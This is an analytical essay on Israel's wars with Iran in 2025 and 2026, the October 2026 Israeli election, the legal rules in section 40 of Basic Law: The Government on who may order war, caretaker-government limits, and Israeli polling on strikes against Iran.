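*The Domestic Response to Operation "Rising Lion"* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) reports that Israelis widely supported the attack and few thought Netanyahu had ordered it mainly for political reasons, but that trust in him soon fell back. His gains in party polls were smaller. Just before the war, a poll for the newspaper *Maariv* put the opposition slightly ahead of his coalition. About a week into the fighting, *Maariv* found that support for Likud had grown and called this a major political victory.

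Likud grew, but its coalition fell short of half the Knesset in every poll. At the start of July, Likud led a party that Naftali Bennett might form by two seats in one poll, according to Jewish Insider's *From Gaza to Tehran* (2025). Another pollster had found a similar lead during the war and a tie after the ceasefire. Likud seems to have drawn some of its new voters from its coalition partners, which would explain why its growth did not lift the coalition out of the minority.

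On 29 June the judges in Netanyahu's trial postponed that week's testimony after he appeared with the heads of Mossad and military intelligence to argue that national security required a delay. Trump publicly demanded an end to the trial, but it continued. In mid-July Gafni's party left the coalition over the conscription law, five weeks after Netanyahu told Gafni about the attack.

### Damage to the nuclear program

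Israel bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan. On 22 June American bombers dropped their heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. By Iran International's count, more than 1,100 Iranians had died.

Officials gave very different estimates of the damage. Netanyahu claimed a "historic victory", and Edelstein said the program had been set back "many years". The US Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment, a low-confidence one that leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. In early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months.

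These officials were partly measuring different things. Rebuilding Natanz and Fordow as industrial plants would take years. Enriching the existing stock from 60% to weapons grade would take far less equipment, which Iran might install in a small hidden plant. Iran would then need to replace the conversion works at Isfahan and the scientists Israel had killed. The estimate of one to two years is reasonable for restoring all of this, but less reliable for a small, secret effort to make one crude bomb.

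The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day Israel attacked, somewhat more than it had measured in May. According to some reports, Iran had moved material out of the sites before the American bombs fell, while some officials thought that most of it was buried in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not say where the uranium was.

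## The February 2026 war with Iran and the October election

Netanyahu called the June 2025 campaign a "historic victory". On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, this time together from the first day. They killed Khamenei within hours and called on Iranians to take over the government. The Iranian government survived, and in October Netanyahu asked Israeli voters to re-elect him so he could finish the job.

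### Why Israel went back so soon

Defence Minister Israel Katz said in March 2026 that Israel had planned to strike Iran around the middle of the year, but moved the date forward because of mass protests that began there on 28 December. The government that claimed victory in 2025 therefore expected to need to attack Iran again within about a year. It had some reason to, because nobody could say where Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was, Iran could rebuild its missile forces, and even the more optimistic official estimates put the delay to its nuclear program at no more than a few years.

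The protests affected both the plan and its date. For years Mossad had studied ways to set off an uprising in Iran and had dismissed them as futile, preferring sanctions and the killing of nuclear scientists. After June 2025 its director, David Barnea, reversed this policy. Under his new plan, several days of bombing and assassinations would cripple Iran's leadership, the opposition would riot, and the state would collapse. Netanyahu adopted the plan. Senior American officials heard it in mid-January and were optimistic despite some doubts.

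In 2026 the head of Mossad designed a war with Iran, whereas Meir Dagan, who held the post in 2010, had used the agency's covert successes to argue against one.

### Trump's decision

The plan depended on American forces, so Trump's consent mattered more than any Israeli minister's. According to The New York Times, Netanyahu spent an hour in the White House Situation Room on 11 February arguing that the Islamic Republic was ready to fall and that a joint attack was certain to win. The next day Vice President JD Vance and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned Trump against the attack. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called Netanyahu's outline "farcical". On 26 February Trump decided to go ahead, telling his aides, "I think we need to do it."

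He seems to have wanted less than Netanyahu did. He was mainly interested in killing Iran's leaders and dismantling its armed forces, and thought changing the government was up to the Iranians. American and Iranian negotiators had been talking again since 6 February. As in June 2025, the bombing interrupted the talks.

Between 2010 and 2012, Israeli generals and American officials together held Netanyahu back from striking Iran. In 2026 the best-documented objections came from Trump's advisers, whom he overruled.

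### Thirty-eight days of strikes

Israeli aircraft killed Khamenei in Tehran on the first day, in an operation planned by Mossad and the CIA. The first strikes also killed the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the head of SPND, the defence research organisation that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh founded. The attackers bombed nuclear sites, military bases and government buildings. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, whom many observers considered Iran's real leader by then. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader.

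Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at several Arab states. It also closed much of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf through which tankers carry much of the world's oil and gas. The war spread to Lebanon, where the health ministry has counted 4,386 dead. For Iran, the country's health ministry gave a toll of 3,528, the Israeli army 6,000 and Hengaw, a human rights group, 7,650. Even the lowest figure is about three times Iran's toll in June 2025.

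No uprising followed. Trump acknowledged that unarmed protesters were afraid that the security forces would shoot them. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, had told his supporters to stay home and wait for his "final call". The United States and Israel also considered backing an offensive by Iranian Kurdish groups, but the Americans lost interest. On 20 March Netanyahu said, "You can't do revolutions from the air," and added that the campaign needed a ground component. Mossad had held a similar view before Barnea changed its policy.

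The main bombing campaign stopped in early April. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June and held technical talks in Switzerland, but the negotiations collapsed, and the United States bombed Iran again around the start of September. It also blockaded Iranian ports. In mid-November The Times of Israel's *Trump says he’d consider it a defeat* (2026) described a "fragile lull" in which Iran had just claimed an attack on an American radar in Bahrain.

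Much less is known about the nuclear program. Three days before the election, Netanyahu told voters in a campaign video that Iran had restarted it (Azulay, 2026, *Three days before election, Netanyahu warns Iran is preparing to destroy Israel*). The video is weak evidence, but the same article cites a stronger source, The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the Pentagon's options for Trump still included strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities. American planners evidently thought that something worth bombing had survived two campaigns or that Iran was repairing it. Neither possibility shows that Iran was close to a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one.

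### Prevention, or a war to replace a government

Israeli and American leaders cited Iran's nuclear program, its missiles and the nature of its government to justify the war. The first two are ordinary grounds for a preventive strike, because they concern what Iran might be able to do in the future. But the state of the nuclear program determined neither the date of the attack nor the war plan. Israel brought the attack forward because Iranians were protesting, and Barnea's plan could have succeeded without destroying any centrifuges.

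One can defend the war as prevention in a broader sense. Sabotage had delayed Iran's enrichment by months at a time, and the bombing of June 2025 had delayed it by perhaps two years. If Iran always rebuilds, only rulers who do not want a bomb can end the danger. Netanyahu tried to bring about a change of regime by bombing, though Amos Yadlin had listed the possibility of such a change among the arguments for waiting.

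This argument has two weaknesses. First, a new government might have kept the nuclear program, which began under the shah. The New York Times reported in May that the two governments had meant to install Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who greatly expanded enrichment as president from 2005 to 2013. If the report was right, the planners do not seem to have worried much about that possibility. Second, a failed attempt to replace the government was likely to make the danger worse. Saddam Hussein put more effort into getting a bomb after Israel bombed Osirak, and Iran's rulers have now seen an enemy kill their supreme leader.

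American officials soon played down the aim of regime change. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the objectives "had nothing to do with the leadership". Trump claimed in June that he had "never cared about regime change", although on the first day of the war he had told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government." In September he urged them to rise up again, and in November he agreed that it would be a defeat if the regime outlasted his term. The statements from February are the best guide to what the leaders intended, because afterwards they had a reason to disown a goal they had missed. On that evidence, Israel fought mainly to replace Iran's government, which it saw as the surest way to stop an Iranian bomb. Trump also hoped the government would be replaced but did not commit himself to that goal.

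### The debate over the election date

Netanyahu had wanted to run for re-election after the fall of the Islamic Republic. *Netanyahu recalculates his election strategy amid shattered regional dreams* (Yerushalmi, 2026) cites people close to his office who said he expected such a victory to overshadow the Hamas attack of October 2023 and win Likud 40 seats. By June the regime was still standing, Israel was fighting in Lebanon, and Trump had rebuked him for planning to bomb southern Beirut during American talks with Iran.

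The law required an election by 27 October. In early June the Knesset gave initial approval to a bill to dissolve itself, which would have allowed a vote between 8 September and 20 October. Aryeh Deri, the leader of the ultra-Orthodox party Shas, wanted 15 September, during the Jewish High Holidays, when he thought religious voters would be easiest to mobilise. Netanyahu preferred the latest possible date, hoping something would improve first. He wanted to give a grand speech at the United Nations and to receive Trump in Israel. Trump had planned to come in May, but a source close to Netanyahu said the prime minister had persuaded him to wait until the campaign. The Knesset served its full term, the first to do so since 1988, and Israelis voted on 27 October.

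Netanyahu's main opponent was Gadi Eisenkot, the former chief of staff who had opposed even Israel's small strike on Iran in April 2024. His new party, Yashar, attracted centrist voters and some on the right. In early June, Eisenkot led Netanyahu for the first time in Channel 12's poll on who was better suited to be prime minister, by 38% to 35%. He told an interviewer that two and a half years of war had brought no definitive success against Iran, Hezbollah or Hamas, and blamed Netanyahu's leadership rather than the army.

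### A campaign on finishing the war

In the last weeks Netanyahu made Iran central to his campaign. He said that Israel's enemies wanted him to lose and that the country's existence was at stake, and he posted an artificial image of a nuclear explosion over Tel Aviv. Trump endorsed him on 18 October and later wrote that the two of them needed to "finish the job".

On 25 October Netanyahu went further than Trump had, saying on television that Trump was ready to act against Iran again if Netanyahu remained prime minister. This implied that Trump might not do so if Eisenkot became prime minister, but IBTimes UK's *Netanyahu Says Trump Could Act Against Iran Again* (2026) notes that Washington had not confirmed any such commitment. The White House said only that there would be no attack before the American midterm elections on 3 November and that the blockade would continue.

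Eisenkot accused Netanyahu of using fear and misleading claims, and said that Trump would work with whoever won. He was probably right, since an American president who wanted to bomb Iran would have little reason to refuse another Israeli government's help. Eisenkot also agreed that Israel must keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, by force or through a US-backed agreement. Reuters' *Israel's election may change its leader, but not Iran war policy* (2026) reported that experts expected the policy to survive a change of prime minister. Voters who feared an Iranian bomb could therefore choose Eisenkot without voting for a softer policy, which weakened Netanyahu's strongest argument.

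### Zamir and the strikes that did not happen

In October, Israeli and foreign news organisations reported that Netanyahu wanted to attack Iran before the vote. The Financial Times wrote that he had planned a major attack for the weekend of 10 October and that Trump had blocked it because he did not want to restart the war before the midterms. Netanyahu called the report biased and untrue.

Freedom Bunker's *Leak Reportedly Exposed Netanyahu & Mossad Chief’s Plan To Attack Iran* (2026) collects several other reports that credited the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, with resisting Netanyahu's plans. On 25 October Channel 12 described an "unprecedented confrontation" in which Zamir resisted an action that might provoke Iran, asked for more discussion, and wanted Netanyahu's signature on documents confirming that it was legal. The New York Times reported that Netanyahu had sought a new air strike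 "for weeks" and that Zamir had blocked it. Zamir also came to suspect that the prime minister was pushing for a smaller operation that could still bring an Iranian response.

On 6 November, Channel 12 reported that Netanyahu and Roman Gofman, who had replaced Barnea at Mossad in June, had prepared an operation inside Iran for the eve of the October election. According to the report, the Americans stopped it after an Israeli security operative alerted Washington by mistake. The Times of Israel's *PM, Mossad chief planned operation inside Iran* (2026) calls this account unsourced and unconfirmed. Netanyahu's office denied it and said he had made clear at the time that an attack before the election was not on the agenda. Ehud Barak, an old rival and critic of Netanyahu, said the prime minister had planned "a provocation" through Mossad without the chief of staff's knowledge.

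These reports disagree about who stopped Netanyahu and whether Zamir was alone. Channels 12 and 13 reported before the vote that he was the only senior security chief opposed, but Channel 12 later reported that several senior officials were opposed. Some of the contradictions disappear if the reports concern two different plans, a large air attack that Trump refused to allow and a smaller covert operation that worried Zamir. Zamir very likely resisted some kind of action, because several news organisations reported it independently and he had warned that a war so close to the vote could force its postponement. Netanyahu's final intentions are much less certain.

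Zamir did not oppose attacking Iran in general, and in June 2025 he had presented the plan to the security cabinet himself. But by October 2026 Israel had fought a much larger war, and an Israeli security source asked The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, what another attack could achieve if the regime had survived 38 days of strikes. According to Channel 12's sources, military leaders also feared that politicians wanted to use Iran for "political benefit".

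A strike could have helped Netanyahu by briefly rallying support for him or by delaying the election. Delay is less likely to have been his aim. Israel postponed its 1973 election because of war, but the Knesset can extend its term only with 80 votes, and his coalition had far fewer. A rally just before polling day would have been more useful, though Iranian missiles landing on Israeli cities during the campaign could just as easily have hurt him.

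### Polls and the result

Netanyahu's coalition won 64 seats in 2022, according to Financial Express' *Israel Election Results 2026 Live Updates* (2026). A majority is 61. In the summer of 2025, after the first war with Iran, most pollsters put the coalition well below a majority, and the much bigger war of 2026 did not win it back. The table compares surveys by Midgam, Channel 12's pollster, with one by Shlomo Filber, a pollster close to Likud who works for the pro-Netanyahu Channel 14.

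| Date | Poll or result | Likud | Yashar | Netanyahu's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | Midgam | 22 | 24 | 50 |
| 5 October | Midgam | 21 | 23 | 49 |
| 22–23 October | Midgam | 21 | 23 | 50 |
| 22 October | Filber | 30 | 20 | 62 |
| 27 October | Result | 27 | 21 | 53 |

Likud won six more seats than Midgam had predicted in a poll four days earlier. Half of this gain came from its coalition partners, so the coalition did only three seats better than predicted. The Jewish opposition parties won eight fewer seats than in the poll, and most of those went to the Arab parties, whose voters turned out in exceptional numbers.

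It is hard to say how much Netanyahu's warnings about Iran contributed. Midgam's polls barely moved after Trump's endorsement on 18 October. If the warnings worked, they worked in the last four days, when Israeli law bans new polls. But Netanyahu was also warning that Arab voters would "steal the elections", which helped rally the right. Alternatively, Midgam may have undercounted Likud voters all along.

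Likud won about a fifth of the vote and the governing parties lost 11 seats, which is difficult to reconcile with The National's interpretation of the result as a sign that Israelis still thought Netanyahu the best person to lead them into war. The opposition did not win either. According to The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026), it had 48 seats, and the remaining 19 went to two Arab-led parties with which Naftali Bennett and Avigdor Lieberman, two of Eisenkot's likely partners, had promised not to govern.

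Begin bombed Osirak three weeks before the 1981 election and could show voters a destroyed reactor. Netanyahu fought his war eight months before the vote without achieving its main aim, so he had to campaign on a promise to strike later. Begin's opponent, Peres, had asked him in writing to leave the reactor alone, while Netanyahu's opponent, Eisenkot, shared his goal. The chief of staff in 1981 pressed for the attack, but the chief of staff in 2026 reportedly resisted one. Likud came first in both elections, but Begin could find enough partners to stay in office.

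After the vote Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister, which Bayer (2026) found would restrict him without necessarily preventing a war, in *Caretaker role could limit Netanyahu but not rule out war with Iran*. On 1 November Channel 12 reported that he had urged Trump to resume the attacks straight after the midterms, but that Trump wanted to give the negotiations more time. Azulay (2026) reported in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government* that President Isaac Herzog chose Eisenkot to try to form a government after 67 members of the new Knesset recommended him. The opposition and the Arab-led parties together hold 67 seats.

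Netanyahu then used Iran as an argument in the coalition talks. On 28 November he offered to let Eisenkot serve first as prime minister in a unity government and then take over himself. He said that the "existential danger" outweighed the largest party's claim to lead, according to JNS's *Netanyahu offers Eisenkot first turn as prime minister in unity government* (2026). Eisenkot invited him to negotiate that night. By 4 December Eisenkot had rejected a further appeal for unity and hoped to present a government within a week, according to a Greek news report, Enikos' *Ισραήλ*. Two days before his mandate was due to expire, he was still negotiating with United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party from Netanyahu's bloc, according to The Times of Israel's *Amid marathon coalition negotiations, Eisenkot meets with Herzog for update* (2026).

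## Who may lawfully take Israel to war

After the election of 27 October 2026, Netanyahu stayed in office as caretaker prime minister, and Israelis argued over whether he could still order an attack on Iran. The main rule is section 40 of Basic Law: The Government. Israel has no single written constitution. Instead, the Knesset passes Basic Laws, which it intends to combine into one eventually.

### What section 40 requires

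Under section 40, the state may begin a war only if the government has decided on it. Since 2018 the same rule has covered any significant military action likely to lead to war "with a near certain degree of probability", as translated in *Recent Developments in Israeli Law* (Sharon 2018). "Government" here means all the ministers, voting as one body. They may delegate the decision to the security cabinet, in general or for a single case. The security cabinet may then use this power only if the prime minister finds good reason to leave the other ministers out. According to *The Authority to Order Military Operations in Israel* (Cohen and Libman 2019), a study by a law professor and a former chief military prosecutor, the government's bill gave the reasons as state security and foreign relations, including the need for secrecy.

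The prime minister therefore cannot decide alone, though he strongly influences who decides with him. By law the security cabinet includes the ministers of defence, justice, foreign affairs, public security and finance. The government may add others he proposes, up to half of all the ministers.

Section 40 does not restrict other military action needed to defend the state and public safety, so a government that describes an operation as defensive and short of war can argue that the full cabinet need not vote on it.

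The Knesset does not have to approve a war. The government must notify the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee, and the prime minister must inform the full Knesset, both as soon as possible. The government must also notify the committee of smaller defensive operations. "As soon as possible" allows the government to wait until the aircraft have struck, so members can question the decision but not stop it.

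### The rules in 1981 and 2007

| Rule in force | Who had to decide on a war | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Basic Law of 1992 | No written rule; in practice the government, under its general powers | Osirak, 1981 |
| Clause of 1992, copied into the Basic Law of 2001 | The whole government | Syria, 2007; the plans against Iran, 2010–2012 |
| 30 April to 17 July 2018 | The government or the security cabinet; in extreme circumstances, the prime minister and defence minister | None |
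| Since 17 July 2018 | The government or the security cabinet | Iran, 2025 and 2026 |

Before 1992, prime ministers consulted as much as they chose. David Ben-Gurion put the 1956 attack on Egypt to the government one day before it began, when French forces were already in the area. Levi Eshkol held eleven meetings of ministers in the three weeks before the 1967 war, but during the war Defence Minister Moshe Dayan ordered the attack on Syria without telling Eshkol or the chief of staff. A Basic Law of 1976 put the army under the government's authority but did not list the decisions that ministers had to make themselves.

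The ministers' October 1980 vote to destroy Osirak therefore satisfied the law at the time, and no written rule barred Begin from choosing the date without them.

By 2007 Israel had a written rule on who could decide to go to war, and whether Olmert complied with it is open to argument. Section 40 of the Basic Law of 2001, which took effect with the elections of January 2003 according to WIPO's *Basic Law* (2001), required the whole government to decide on a war and did not mention delegation. Olmert took the strike on Syria to the security cabinet, which left its form and timing to three ministers. This was lawful only if the strike counted as defensive military action rather than the start of a war. In 2016 a committee chaired by Yaakov Amidror, who had checked the evidence on the reactor for Olmert, concluded that the security cabinet could approve defensive operations, but advised the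 government to confirm this formally. That reading of the law supports Olmert.

The clause was also in force in 2010, when Dagan correctly told Netanyahu and Barak that only the cabinet could legally decide on war. But they had only ordered the army to raise its readiness, and although Ashkenazi feared this could lead to war, the section did not then cover such steps.

### The two-minister power of 2018

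After the 2014 Gaza war, the state comptroller, who audits the government, found that members of the security cabinet did not know whether the law let their committee make decisions or only give advice. Netanyahu appointed Amidror's committee in response, and in January 2018 the government published a bill to let the security cabinet decide on war.

The Knesset passed the amendment on 30 April 2018 by 62 votes to 41, according to JTA's *New law allows Israel’s prime minister and defense minister to declare war*. The final version included a power that was not in the published bill, allowing the prime minister and the defence minister to authorise a military operation by themselves in "extreme conditions", which the law did not define. Harkov (2018), in *Gov't backtracks on law allowing PM, defense minister to declare war*, explains that they could do so when the matter was urgent and there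 was no time to gather a quorum of the security cabinet. That evening Netanyahu presented the stolen Iranian nuclear archive, and Al-Monitor complained that his speech had overshadowed any serious debate on the law.

A prime minister may also serve as defence minister, as Begin did in 1981. According to an article published by JISS, an Israeli think tank, the amendment could then leave the decision on a full-scale war to one person, and even right-wing politicians and analysts objected. In *Who Will Make the Decision?*, Perl Finkel and Sher (2018) doubted that Israel had needed new legislation and thought the final version went too far.

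The best argument for the power was speed, since missiles might be in the air before ministers could meet. But section 40 already allowed action to defend the state. The new power would have mattered most when Israel attacked first, and in those cases ministers would usually have had time to vote.

The government backed down within a month. On 17 July the Knesset repealed the two-minister power by 77 votes to 16, according to World Israel News' *Only cabinet majority can declare war, not prime minister, says amended law*. It kept the rest of the amendment. Four months later Netanyahu, already prime minister, also became defence minister. Without the repeal, he could have claimed the power for himself alone.

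Cohen and Libman doubt that the repeal fully ruled out a decision by a very small group. They want the Knesset to limit the security cabinet's ability to decide with only some of its members, and to require a vote on every significant military action, whether or not anyone calls it a war. The second proposal would close the larger gap, because ministers must now approve a small operation only if war is almost certain to follow. In October 2026 Zamir reportedly feared that Netanyahu wanted a limited action that might provoke Iran. A prime minister could avoid a vote on such an action by saying that it probably would not lead to war.

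### How far the courts will go

The main ruling comes from the 2006 Lebanon war. After Hezbollah killed eight Israeli soldiers and captured two, the government decided on a broad military operation in Lebanon. Yossi Beilin, a left-wing politician, petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the government had breached section 40 by not declaring war and asking the court to order a declaration. The government replied that it was conducting defensive military operations, which the section exempted.

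Justice Dorit Beinisch ruled against Beilin on 1 August, while the fighting continued. She wrote that it was very important for the government to decide on significant combat and for the Knesset to oversee it, and she accepted that the public might well see the situation as a war. But she held that this did not make it a war for the purposes of section 40, because a formal declaration could have serious consequences for foreign relations and most states no longer issue them. She also held that the government had wide discretion in foreign and security policy and could reasonably treat its operation as self-defence against aggression.

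Cohen and Libman conclude that the court interpreted "war" extremely narrowly. If weeks of rocket fire and a large Israeli offensive did not have to count as a war, few operations would. Since the 2018 amendment, a government has been less able to avoid a vote by relying on this interpretation, because it must also vote on action that is nearly certain to lead to war. However, the government itself judges how likely war is, using secret intelligence, and the court, which deferred to the government in 2006, is unlikely to substitute its own estimate.

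The ruling gives less support to a prime minister who skips the vote. Beinisch noted that the government had in any case done what the section required for a war: all the ministers had voted, the committee had received notice, and the prime minister had spoken in the Knesset. In 2006 Israel was also responding to an attack, so a preventive strike would be harder to describe as self-defence against aggression.

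### Caretaker powers and Iran

Section 40 does not distinguish between ordinary and caretaker governments, as Zimuky and Eichner (2026) explain in *Israel's caretaker government can go to war with Iran despite legal constraints*. Netanyahu could therefore have gone to war with Iran after the election if the government or, under delegated authority, the security cabinet voted for it. He and Defence Minister Israel Katz could not have done so by themselves. Zimuky and Eichner expected the ministers to approve unanimously.

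The duty of restraint, which comes from the attorney general's guidelines and Supreme Court rulings, was a greater constraint. Under the guidelines, an outgoing government must hold back on matters that are not particularly necessary or urgent, so that it does not leave its successor with something irreversible. Ministers must also consult their ministry's legal adviser before deciding anything outside routine administration. Or Asher, a researcher at the Tachlith Institute in Tel Aviv, told Bayer that security was the clearest exception to this duty. But the exception depends on urgency, since the court has told caretaker governments to avoid far-reaching decisions without a pressing reason.

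Caretaker governments had launched two operations in Gaza, one under Netanyahu in May 2021 (Guardian of the Walls) and one under Yair Lapid in August 2022 (Breaking Dawn). Zimuky and Eichner consider them weak precedents for a war with Iran because both were limited in scope and responded to specific intelligence warnings. Hamas had also fired rockets at Jerusalem before the 2021 operation. Breaking Dawn is the closer parallel because Israel struck first, but Israel said the militant group it targeted was about to attack, which would make the strike pre-emptive.

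A preventive strike is much harder to justify under the duty of restraint, because a new government might take office before the danger arrives. Netanyahu would have needed to show that Israel would lose its chance to act within weeks, as Begin argued about Osirak's start-up. In November, Israeli security officials made only a weaker argument, telling the broadcaster KAN that Israel's earlier gains against Iran would erode the longer it went without an attack or an agreement. Gradual erosion is a reason to act at some point, but it does not explain why the decision could not wait for the next government.

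Netanyahu's lawyers could also have argued that a strike would continue the war of February 2026 rather than begin a new one. This resembles the 1981 claim that Israel had been at war with Iraq since 1948. The argument might have weakened the case for a new vote under section 40, but the duty of restraint would still have applied.

### The dispute of November 2026

On election night Eisenkot called Netanyahu "a caretaker prime minister, without a mandate or confidence" and warned him not to use Israel's security for political ends. On 11 November, three days after receiving the mandate to form a government, he wrote to Netanyahu opposing any use of force "without a direct and immediate threat that cannot be postponed", a standard close to the test in the guidelines. The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu to convene Israel's Security Cabinet* (2026) reports that Netanyahu called the public letter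 irresponsible and said his government had based its decisions only on security, in full coordination with the defence establishment.

The same article reported that the security cabinet had told the army to raise its readiness for a possible strike on Iran, although the cabinet had not met since 5 October. If both reports were right, the ministers gave the order on or before that date, or gave it without meeting. They were due to meet again on 15 November.

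Avigdor Lieberman, one of Eisenkot's partners, said a caretaker government could not make decisions that might drag Israel into a war without parliamentary oversight and the agreement of "all security officials", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Avigdor Liberman warns Netanyahu's government against 'dragging' Israel into Iran war*. This goes further than Section 40, which requires notice to the Knesset but not the consent of the security chiefs.

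Knesset oversight was nevertheless weak at a critical time. Lieberman was about to chair the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee, which receives the notice of a war, but Netanyahu's bloc reportedly delayed the final vote on his appointment. Until that vote, he could not see classified material as chairman. Eisenkot said Netanyahu had refused to brief him. The prime minister must brief the leader of the opposition at least once a month, but the new Knesset had not yet appointed one. Eisenkot asked the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, to intervene, and received a briefing on 12 November.

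After a security assessment with Zamir and other officers, Katz defended the government's authority, saying that decisions were made in coordination with the military command, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, which relayed Israeli reports. The site also reported that Zamir had reservations about Israel striking alone at that time, and that a briefing had not convinced Eisenkot that the intelligence called for an urgent attack. Zimuky and Eichner had written that before the election Zamir objected only to the timing. If all these reports are accurate, his objection had widened to include acting without the Americans. His doubts would have made it difficult for a caretaker government to claim that the matter was urgent.

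Trump's position probably restrained Netanyahu more than the law did. After the American midterms, Trump told CBS that he saw no reason to escalate, while Netanyahu still argued that only the fall of the Iranian regime would end the danger, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Can Netanyahu launch another war against Iran while leading a caretaker government?* (2026). On 29 November Trump told Axios, "You have to find out who the government is" before striking Iran. He added that he had not given Netanyahu a green light, Hindustan Times reported. Eisenkot's party welcomed this as a call for "the broadest possible national consensus", although Trump had asked only for a government. His remark had no legal force in Israel, but Israel had relied on American forces in both of its wars with Iran, and striking alone would have risked a break with Washington.

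### The deadline of 6 December

Unity talks between Eisenkot and Netanyahu deadlocked on 30 November. Eisenkot then tried to build a coalition that included United Torah Judaism, or failing that a minority government. On 2 December his ally Naftali Bennett said he would not support a government that depended on the Joint List, the larger of the two Arab-led parties. The other six lawmakers elected with Bennett broke with him the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Gadi Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires*. Late on 5 December they agreed to join Eisenkot's party, which would give it 27 seats, as many as Likud, the Palestinian news agency Wattan reported.

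A day before his mandate expired, Eisenkot had still not told President Herzog that he could form a government. The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot said planning to declare he can form government* reported that Channel 12 expected him to do so by Sunday 6 December, while Channel 13 said he was considering asking for the 14-day extension. News' *Israel's Eisenkot plans to announce new government on Sunday* (2026) reported that the government was expected to be sworn in on 9 December.

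An announcement alone would not remove Netanyahu. The Knesset would have to hold a confidence vote within seven days, according to Enikos, and until Eisenkot won it, Netanyahu's ministers would keep their powers under section 40. Eisenkot would need only more votes for him than against, not 61 votes, as Rosenberg (2026) explains in *Build your own coalition*. Netanyahu's bloc was five seats larger than Eisenkot's, so Eisenkot needed United Torah Judaism to change sides or some members of the Arab-led parties to vote for him. A minority government formed this way would have the same legal power to attack Iran as one with a large majority.

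If Eisenkot failed to form a government, Herzog could give another member of the Knesset a chance. The Yeshiva World's *POLITICAL DEADLOCK* (2026) calculated that the process could last into February 2027 and lead to another election in May. Netanyahu could then remain caretaker prime minister for more than half a year after losing his majority. The longer that lasted, the harder it would be to insist that every decision on Iran wait for a new government.

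## What Israelis have thought about striking Iran, 2009 to 2026

Israeli governments have long argued that an Iranian bomb would threaten Israel's existence, but in 2009 most Israelis did not expect one to change their lives. In a survey for INSS, reported by the Taipei Times (2009), 80% expected no change if Iran got nuclear weapons, 11% said they would consider emigrating and 9% would consider moving within Israel. About a fifth thought Iran would use the weapons to try to destroy Israel. These answers are a poor guide to support for a strike, because people who fear a bomb only a little may still want to prevent it, and people who fear it greatly may doubt that bombing would help.

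Most of the later figures come from INSS and the Israel Democracy Institute, a research institute in Jerusalem. Each usually interviews 600 to 950 adults, mostly online, in Hebrew and Arabic. The margin of error is 3 or 4 percentage points for the whole sample, but about 8 for Arab citizens when a survey includes 150 of them, and about 10 when it includes 100. The table lists the main questions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the share in favor and the second is the share opposed.

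| Interviews | Pollster and sample | Question | All | Jews | Arabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published June 2009 | INSS | Effect of a nuclear-armed Iran on their lives | 80% expect none | – | – |
| 15–16 June 2025 | INSS, 951 | Israel's attack on Iran | 73–18% | 88% for | – |
| 15–16 June 2025 | Hebrew University, 1,057 | Israel's military strike | 70–16% | 83–5% | 12–68% |
| 15–17 June 2025 | Israel Democracy Institute, 737 | Israel's decision to attack | 70–13%; 10% for, but at another time | 82–3%; 10% | 11–65%; 12% |
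| 25–29 January 2026 | Israel Democracy Institute | Joining an American attack from the outset, or only responding if Iran attacks Israel | 44% join, 50% respond | 48% join, 46% respond | 25% join |
| January 2026 | *Maariv* | Joining an American attack | 44% in any case, 29% on conditions | – | – |
| Published 19 February 2026 | Channel 12 | Joining an American strike | 59–29% | – | – |
| 17–22 February 2026 | INSS, 951 | Attacking alone if an American deal with Iran rules out an American attack | 50.5–36.5% | 56.5% for | 26.5–61.5% |
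| 23 February–1 March 2026 | Israel Democracy Institute, 765 | Same as in January | 49% join, 44% respond | 53% join, 41% respond | 29% join, 59% respond |
| 1–2 March 2026 | INSS, 954 | The Israeli-American attack | 80.5–13.5% | – | – |
| 2–3 March 2026 | Israel Democracy Institute, 599 | The joint operation | 82% for | 93% for | 26% for |
| 9–10 April 2026 | INSS, 953 | The ceasefire | 29–61% | 20–70% | 66–28% |
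| 16–22 June 2026 | INSS, 957 | Action against Iran even at the cost of a confrontation with Trump | 52–35% | 61–25% | 16–74% |
| September 2026 | INSS | An attack that Israel initiates | 40–46% | – | – |

### With America, without it, or against its wishes

In 2012, most Israelis opposed attacking Iran without American support. In 2026, pollsters asked about several forms of American involvement within a few months, and responses changed substantially with small changes in the question.

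In January, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israelis Divided on Participation in a Potential US Attack on Iran* (2026) reported that 44% wanted to join an American attack from the start, while 50% wanted Israel to respond only if Iran attacked it. A *Maariv* poll that month also found that 44% would join whatever Iran did, and another 29% would join only if Iran attacked Israel or prepared to. The Jerusalem Post combined the two *Maariv* groups, which total 73%, and reported that a "clear majority" of 70% supported joining. Combining the two groups in the Israel Democracy Institute's poll the same way would give 94%.

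Channel 12's February poll found more support for joining an American strike, with 59% in favor and 29% opposed, according to *59% of Israelis support joining potential US strikes on Iran, poll finds* (2026). The Israel Democracy Institute's February survey, which again offered the option of waiting for an Iranian attack, found 49% in favor. Some of the Channel 12 respondents who favored joining would probably have chosen to wait if the poll had offered that option.

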